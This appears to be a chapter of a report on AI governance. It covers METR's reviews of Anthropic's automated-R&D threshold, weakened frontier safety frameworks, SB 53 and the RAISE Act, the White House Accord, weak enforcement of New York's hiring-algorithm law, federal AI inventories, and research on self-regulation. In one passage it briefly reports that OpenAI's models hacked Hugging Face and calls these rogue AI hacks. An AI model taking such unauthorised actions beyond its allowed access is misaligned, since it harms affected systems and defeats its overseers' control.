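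METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intended as an early warning. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

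Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it that the company's own figures were within 2% of the threshold. No available measurement is that precise. In METR's main analysis of the period after October 2025, scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. With that much uncertainty, Anthropic's staff had to use their own judgment to decide whether the company had crossed the policy's threshold. Either answer was defensible, and they chose the more comfortable one, "not yet".

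METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day as the review. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably explained most of the increase. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

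Five days later Anthropic told investors, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

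Anthropic deserves some credit for taking expectations into account. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected to go. It had also redacted forecasts from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

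Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it met the threshold. Its policy commits it to plans such as recording all critical AI development, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

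Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company may have been most forthcoming in the prospectus because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors. It faced no comparable penalty for a vague sentence in its August report. Anthropic had revised the passage in the prospectus twice in just over two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

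METR's independence has varied with the terms of each job. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it was unpaid and had ten working days of access for its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and could say where Anthropic had removed material. These were METR's best terms, but this assessment was also the most heavily redacted, probably because METR had seen far more sensitive information.

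### Promises withdrawn and safeguards added

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which removes most of the force of that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe.

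OpenAI made a similar change when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

Both companies have a reasonable argument, because a safety rule protects nobody if it only drives customers to a careless competitor. But if every developer may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for all. A company can also recognize carelessness more easily in a rival than in itself. The argument supports a rule that binds all developers at once, but both companies have weakened their promises before any such rule exists.

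Frameworks have also made companies take precautions they might otherwise have skipped. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections that its policy reserved for models able to help people make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model had this ability, but it could no longer rule it out. It added classifiers to block dangerous answers and tightened its security against theft of the model. A company could have called the tests inconclusive and released the model without these protections. Anthropic's later discovery of the eleven-month gap weakens this example, but a classifier with a gap still blocks some dangerous requests.

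Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes Anthropic's delay of Mythos' public release to safety concerns. The delay was a costlier decision, but it is weaker evidence that frameworks work. The concern was the model's skill at finding security flaws, while the thresholds in Anthropic's policy have mainly covered weapons and automated research. Executives probably used their own judgement. They could decide the opposite next time without breaking the policy.

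### State laws that enforce the companies' own words

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a misleading statement about following it, risks a civil penalty. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach from 2027, as does a law in Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three laws.

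| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
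| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Takes companies to court | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Neither state sets its own safety threshold. A developer that promises 500 hours of testing by outside experts can therefore break the law by doing 400, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing". SB 53 limits this problem by listing topics that a framework must cover and requiring companies to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, though they can still legally loosen their frameworks. A court might also accept a thorough document as proof of a thorough process, as Edelman found judges doing with employers' complaint procedures.

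The fines are small for such companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer subject to the heaviest duties, and far less for the leading developers. In the invented example earlier, thorough testing cost €20 million and paper compliance €2 million. With a maximum fine of €3 million, paper compliance would be cheaper even if the regulator caught the company every time. The total penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations, since a company that skipped a test for ten models might face ten penalties or one. A lawsuit also brings publicity and forces a company to hand over internal documents, which may worry executives more than the fine.

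California gave the work to existing offices, and its Office of Emergency Services spends most of its time on disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York is building new capacity, but slowly. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened a registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to use it (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week after the portal opened, Letitia James, the state's attorney general, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

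California's SB 53 did not apply in its first serious test, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and as far as is known, this one involved none of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the gap a mistake. The weak reporting rule prevented enforcement here, regardless of staff or money.

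Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, still announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the suit, Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

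Public nuisance law is much older than AI regulation, and lawsuits over deceptive claims do not require an AI-specific law either. An experienced prosecutor with broad powers went from investigation to lawsuit in about three months, faster than the EU's AI Office could open a formal case over the same incident. If the allegation holds up in court, developers will have reason to describe their safety work accurately in every state where such lawsuits are possible, though they may also decide to describe less of it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

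### The White House Accord

Companies are still making pledges at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 pledge, are not among the six. The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

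The accord had four commitments and no dates. In early December the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
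| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for these controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement on 2023 because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the roadmap is the only one of the five steps that companies must announce. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that never sees an unreleased model. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the contract's terms will matter more than its existence, especially who may redact the findings and whether the auditor may disclose that something was redacted.

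The deadlines will also affect signatories differently. Anthropic already has a safety team and outside reviewers, so it may have to change little. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a model safety team there would have less to monitor. The accord therefore repeats one of the faults Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledge, which gave the same commitments to companies in different businesses.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date, but the administration can put pressure on the signatories in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Companies that remember those controls may not treat the voluntary deadlines as optional, at least while the White House cares whether they meet them.

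## Detecting violations: New York's hiring-algorithm law and US agencies' AI inventories

It is hard to say how often AI companies break their own safety rules, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Detection is easier to study where a rule requires disclosure. New York City requires employers to publish audits of the software that screens job applicants, and the US government publishes lists of the AI systems its agencies use. Outsiders have reviewed both sets of documents, and state auditors also repeated some of the city regulator's checks.

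### A duty that employers apply to themselves

New York passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people applying for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

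The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate an employer for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded, puts the maximum for a full year at $547,500. It also notes that the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

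A tool falls under DCWP's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

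### What 155 students could find

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had posted both.

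According to the study, its findings do not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. It uses the term "null compliance" for cases in which a document is missing and outsiders cannot tell whether the employer had to publish it. An employer might not use a covered tool, might have told applicants about the tool by email, which the law allows, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. Other explanations would point to a breach, such as an employer being unaware of the law, using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or keeping its audit private. Some employers may have posted their documents where the students did not find them.

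Employers sent 26 replies to follow-up emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had changed that company's conduct, but its website looked the same as that of a company violating the law.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began, though it may also have stopped using the tool.

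Employers have a motive for withholding a bad result. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue for far more than the city's maximum fine. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking Local Law 144 would risk less money than publishing the result.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years.

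The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has confirmed all 17, and one company may account for several. But even if only eight were real, including the one the department found, the department would have missed seven.

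The department had a written procedure for such reviews and could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, had told the City Council in June 2025 that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). That is a fair complaint about money, but it does much less to explain why the department did not consult the technology office, which had already advised it on the rules.

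Another weakness was that the department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The check therefore could not catch employers that had published nothing, and those with poor audits ran a small risk of being caught.

The complaint line also worked badly. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general enquiry number, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, of 12 calls, three reached the department, eight went to the state labour department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. With only 12 calls, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Most of the calls were also not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so the official total of two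 is partly a result of how the city handled calls.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, advice from the city's technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that the agency declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the problems the auditors had found.

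Those refusals matter more than most of the promises, which mainly improve how complaints are handled when there are very few complaints. The department's reassurance about non-compliance is also weak, because it had looked at only 32 companies and probably missed most of the problems there. Even if violations were widespread, it would have had little evidence of them.

Sources disagree about whether the department may look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no proactive powers to investigate, while Timko and Schmidt's account of the audit says the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be partly right. The department needs no special power to read an employer's website, but an employer that denied using a covered tool might refuse to show how it hires. If so, the department's powers are weakest against employers that have published nothing.

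### New leadership in New York

DCWP has changed considerably since the audit. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has led it since about January 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it now has a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

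In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). Local Law 144 would be an obvious one to enforce. But the new measures that WilmerHale describes in most detail concern prices, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots, so it is too early to say that the extra capacity is being used on hiring.

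New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A bill that council member Julie Won introduced in May would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. According to Hoodline, the office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties. The portal would let people complain without phoning, but it would not help applicants who did not know that software had rejected them.

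### Answers that disappear from the federal inventories

The US government checks its own use of AI partly through a questionnaire from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Agencies must list the AI systems they use and answer questions about each, including how they manage its risks. OMB publishes the answers as an inventory.

dos Santos and Mosconi (2026), in *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, analysed 1,757 deployments from the inventory alongside two other sources, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and a database of AI incidents. A majority of the deployments reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. dos Santos and Mosconi call this "governance theater". Sorting systems by risk did not fix the problem. Reported approvals went with a system being in use, while substantive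 safeguards went with its not being in use. Safeguards may slow systems down, or careful agencies may both add safeguards and hold systems back, and data of this kind cannot separate the two. The sample is also smaller than the full official files for 2024 (2,133 entries) or 2025 (3,611), so the pattern may not hold in the same proportions across the government.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures. It links entries for the same system across the official files for 2023, 2024 and 2025, using names and identifiers where these matched and a similarity score plus a manual check where they did not. This produced 1,332 systems that could be followed from 2024 to 2025. In 2024 the strictest category covered systems that affect people's rights or safety, and in 2025 OMB merged these into a single "high-impact"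 category.

| Group of AI uses | What agencies reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All entries, 2024 | Complete documentation available for review | 17.2% |
| High-impact uses in operation, 2025 | Question about potential impacts left blank | 44.9% (102 uses) |
| High-impact uses in operation, 2025 | Training for operators in place | 18.1% |
| Linked uses in the strictest category in 2024 | Moved out of it by 2025 | 16.2% (44 of 272) |

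The last row matters most for detection because agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems. An agency that moves a system out of that category no longer has to answer them. Of the 44 systems that moved, 28 went straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. The other 16 went to an intermediate category that does require a written reason. In that category, the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, including some that had not been in the strictest category before.

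Classification could also vary within a department. The Bureau of Prisons and the Office of Justice Programs both listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but only the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact.

Blank answers in the inventories are hard to interpret, as missing notices were in New York. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers about potential impacts. It may have had no safeguards, or it may not yet have finished the paperwork. After a deadline in April 2026, it completed its answers for most systems and moved the rest into categories that did not require them. Answers can also be missing because OMB dropped the question. In 2024 OMB asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement, but it removed that question in 2025.

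Some agencies changed their answers without saying why. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported that people could contest the results of Hurricane Score, which it used to help decide what requirements to place on individuals. In 2025 it reported that the law did not allow appeals. It also removed country of origin from the personal characteristics it listed for the system. Readers would notice these changes only by comparing the two years' reports. The department retired the system in July 2026.

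Das and colleagues examined what agencies reported and did not observe what their staff did. Their method may also have missed systems that agencies renamed heavily, and they read closely only the entries subject to the most questions. The figures are therefore good evidence of gaps in reporting but weaker evidence of gaps in practice, since an agency could have completed every field and still have untrained operators.

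### When the people harmed cannot see the violation

Complaints are a sensible way to find many kinds of violation. A customer who cannot cancel a subscription knows it, and may be angry enough to report it. Much of DCWP's work involves violations like this, which may be why it also relied on complaints for hiring tools. Complaints cost a regulator little and direct it to problems that people care about. They can also reveal problems that no inspector would have thought to look for.

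An applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually gets the same short email as other rejected applicants. The required notice would tell the applicant about the tool, so an employer that fails to send one also removes the main prompt for a complaint. Even an applicant who finds an audit report can hardly judge whether the auditor was independent. Yet the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit.

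A hypothetical example shows how few complaints to expect. Suppose employers reject 100,000 applicants with tools that break the law. One in 100 applicants suspects that software was involved, one in 20 of those knows that a law exists, and one in five of those calls the city. If three-quarters of the resulting ten calls never reach the department, it receives two or three complaints and may conclude that employers are complying. Even if the phone line were fixed and every call got through, the department would receive only ten complaints.

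Data protection authorities that rely on complaints also miss violations that no one reports. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because the person harmed may never learn that a system was used in the decision, let alone that its developer skipped a test.

A regulator that starts its own checks does not have to rely on victims noticing violations, but it must decide where to look. The Comptroller suggested following up discrimination cases and consumer complaints at federal agencies. Such leads are efficient but still steer the regulator toward violations that somebody has noticed. Random selection avoids this. If one employer in ten were breaking the law, a department that examined 60 at random could expect to find about six, provided its staff could recognise violations and had the right to see how each company hires. Random selection would also make it harder for a company to complain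 that it had been singled out.

Lawmakers could make these checks much easier by requiring explanations where employers and agencies can now stay silent. New York, for example, could require every large employer to state each year whether it used software to screen applicants and, if it did but had no audit, why the law did not apply. A missing statement would then be a violation that a clerk could spot. Das and colleagues similarly propose that federal agencies explain every move into or out of the inventory's strictest category, and distinguish a blank that is still pending from a question that no longer applies.

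Such statements would add paperwork for employers that use no software, and some employers would lie. But an investigator would have a specific claim to test. Proving that a company uses a program it has denied using is much simpler than proving how much weight its managers gave to the program's score.

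## What turns a formal structure into a working one

New York's consumer department hardly enforced its hiring-algorithm law for two years, and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Some bodies in this position carry on as before, but in others a structure that was mostly for show begins to govern conduct, which sociologists call recoupling. The most useful studies of recoupling measure what organisations did after adopting a rule, and cover pollution, human rights, hiring and schools, which have much longer records than AI does.

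### Promises without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry fell during the 1980s, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

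*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. American factories above a certain size must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government, which publishes the figures. King and Lenox used these figures to follow 3,606 chemical factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Without that comparison, a large plant making artificial fibres would look worse than a small one making industrial gases, however well its managers ran it.

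Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Membership did not measurably speed up their improvement. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that protected bad companies from pressure by making them hard to tell from good ones.

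In some of King and Lenox's models, members even improved more slowly than non-members, but this result lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The figures cover only emissions, but the codes also dealt with emergencies, transport and workers' safety. The study is good evidence that the programme did not make members cut pollution faster, but only weak evidence that it held them back.

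Voluntary promises have worked better where inspectors were already visiting. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, a plant that reported its own violations and promised to police itself could receive a lower penalty. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through.

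Plants chose whether to make the promise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. But the finding about poor records makes sense, and it limits what a regulator can expect from pledges, which are least reliable from the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace deterrence. The White House pledges of 2023 were more like Responsible Care than the Clean Air Act promises, because nobody was responsible for checking them.

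### Outsiders with a text to quote

King and Lenox came to think that an industry's own rules need "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the companies and know enough to judge them. Their main comparison is with the safety institute set up by the American nuclear industry, which had a strong public regulator behind it and fewer members than the chemical association. The institute twice showed the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

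Responsible Care later moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a reply to the research saying that the programme had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise". King is not the best judge of his own work's influence, and a programme with verifiers may still fail to cut pollution. But it is plausible that the research helped, because the law had made every large factory publish its emissions, which allowed outsiders to embarrass the industry. King and Lenox point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies face no comparable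 duty to publish figures on how their models behave.

International human rights treaties are a harder test, because no court or inspector can force most governments to keep them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They graded each government every year on a five-point scale for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, relying mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. They related these grades to how many of six UN treaties the government had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to, controlling for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

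Their model gives the following chances that an otherwise average state would practise widespread repression, the middle grade on the scale:

| Type of government | Links to international groups | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |

Strong links to international groups are associated with a lower chance of repression, by seven to nine percentage points in every case. Ratifying all six human rights treaties is associated with a chance 12 to 14 points higher. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think governments may ratify to avoid pressure, since other states stop pressing them afterwards. They cannot tell whether ratification causes repression or fails to stop governments that were already becoming more violent.

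The apparent harm from treaties is also the less certain of their two findings. When they allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year, the estimated effect of treaties halved and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of links to international groups remained. The safest conclusion is that ratification alone did not help. The links may not have caused the improvement associated with them, because international groups may find it easier to recruit in countries that are already becoming freer in ways a democracy score misses.

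Still, the study complicates Floridi's worry that empty declarations reduce the pressure for binding rules. A declaration can shield governments or companies from that pressure, but it also gives campaigners a text to quote against them. California's attorney general is doing something similar by suing OpenAI partly over its safety claims. The benefit depends on an outside group having the time, knowledge and contacts to use the text, so a pledge that no such group monitors is likely only to reduce the pressure.

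### Somebody inside whose job it is

Outside pressure still has to reach the people who do the work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, examined which diversity measures changed who became a manager in American companies. They combined employers' yearly staffing reports to the federal government with a survey asking 708 private workplaces when they had adopted any of seven common measures. The data run from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace, which allowed a comparison of each workplace before and after a change.

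Three of the measures made somebody responsible for results: affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff. Two others, diversity training and appraisals that took diversity into account, were meant to change managers' attitudes. The last two, mentoring and networking programmes, were meant to help women and minority staff make contacts.

The measures that assigned responsibility led to the broadest increases in the shares of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and appraisals were the least effective. All four worked better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training and only 11% had full-time diversity staff.

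A company that hires a diversity officer may already have decided to change, and comparing it with its own past does not rule that out. Many of the adoption dates also came from personnel managers' memories of events long ago, although the results held when Kalev and colleagues used only the years from 1990. The government's "management" category covers everyone from the lower ranks to the chief executive, so the study cannot show whether anyone reached the top.

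The findings seem to conflict with Edelman's account of American employers, in which equal-opportunity offices mainly reassured judges. Both can be right, because an office can reassure a judge whether or not it does anything. In the 2006 study, the effective offices had somebody who set goals, checked progress every year and reported to managers. Federal contractors also had to satisfy an outside reviewer, and some of the measures worked better for them. Even so, 7% of the contractors in the sample had never written the affirmative action plan the government required.

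*From Ritual to Reality* (2010), by the sociologist András Tilcsik, follows a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a formula for allocating its budget. Its older officials kept distributing money by judgement and negotiation, then produced paperwork to suggest that they had used the formula. Keeping up this appearance required technical training, so the agency hired people who had it. These newcomers believed in the formula, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency started to use it. Nobody outside had forced the change, and the leaders who first adopted the formula for show had not planned it.

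Recoupling can also come from above. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett observed an urban American elementary school that was officially committed to accountability but had long let teachers run their classrooms as they liked. A new principal took the commitment seriously and began to monitor teaching closely. Her policy changed classroom practice, but the teachers described the result as "turmoil". They lost their familiar ways of working, no longer knew what counted as doing the job well, and organised against the principal.

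Each study covers a single organisation, so neither can show how common such changes are. Hallett's study is a warning to reformers, because the new principal ended not only the pretence of compliance but also the loose arrangement that had let experienced teachers do their work. Similarly, if an AI company's engineers have good safety habits that its official policy does not mention, a new compliance chief who insisted on every line of the policy might replace those habits with paperwork. It would be sensible to find out what people are doing instead of following the rule, and whether it works, before tightening control.

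Tilcsik's study gives a reason for patience with AI bodies that still look ceremonial. Even to write convincing reports, a safety institute or compliance department has to hire specialists. Some of these specialists will want the reports to matter, though they may leave if nobody listens.

### Persuasion with a threat behind it

Some regulators argue that companies obey only when they fear punishment, while others argue that punishment makes cooperative companies hostile. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should start with advice and persuasion. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves on to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or withdraws the company's licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator eases off.

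They drew this sequence as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. Persuasion works only if companies believe that the regulator will move to harsher measures. It also needs the middle steps, because a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will rarely use it, and companies know that. The EU's power to withdraw an AI model from the market has this weakness, so the AI Office's requests for information and the Commission's fines need to work as intermediate steps.

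On this theory, a regulator that issues few fines may be doing very well. Short and Toffel's results fit the theory, since plants kept their promises most often when inspectors were close by but had not made an explicit threat. The finding about plants with poor records also fits, because regulators need the upper steps for those companies. When courts delay a fine for years, as they have with most of Ireland's large data protection fines, persuasion becomes weaker in every other case.

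The European Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is a recent example of a new unit starting to work in practice. The law's duties began to apply to the largest online platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, on 18 December that year. By the end of 2025 it had also opened cases against TikTok, Meta, AliExpress, Temu and four pornography sites.

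The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. It fined X €120 million for a paid blue tick that misled users about which accounts X had verified, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. These faults are fairly easy to see from outside. The Commission had not yet decided the part of the case about how X dealt with illegal content, which is much harder to judge.

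On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to improve its advertising archive and did not fine the company. The Commission had objected to both companies' archives in formal preliminary findings, but only TikTok offered a remedy that satisfied it. Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend treating the two companies differently for that reason.

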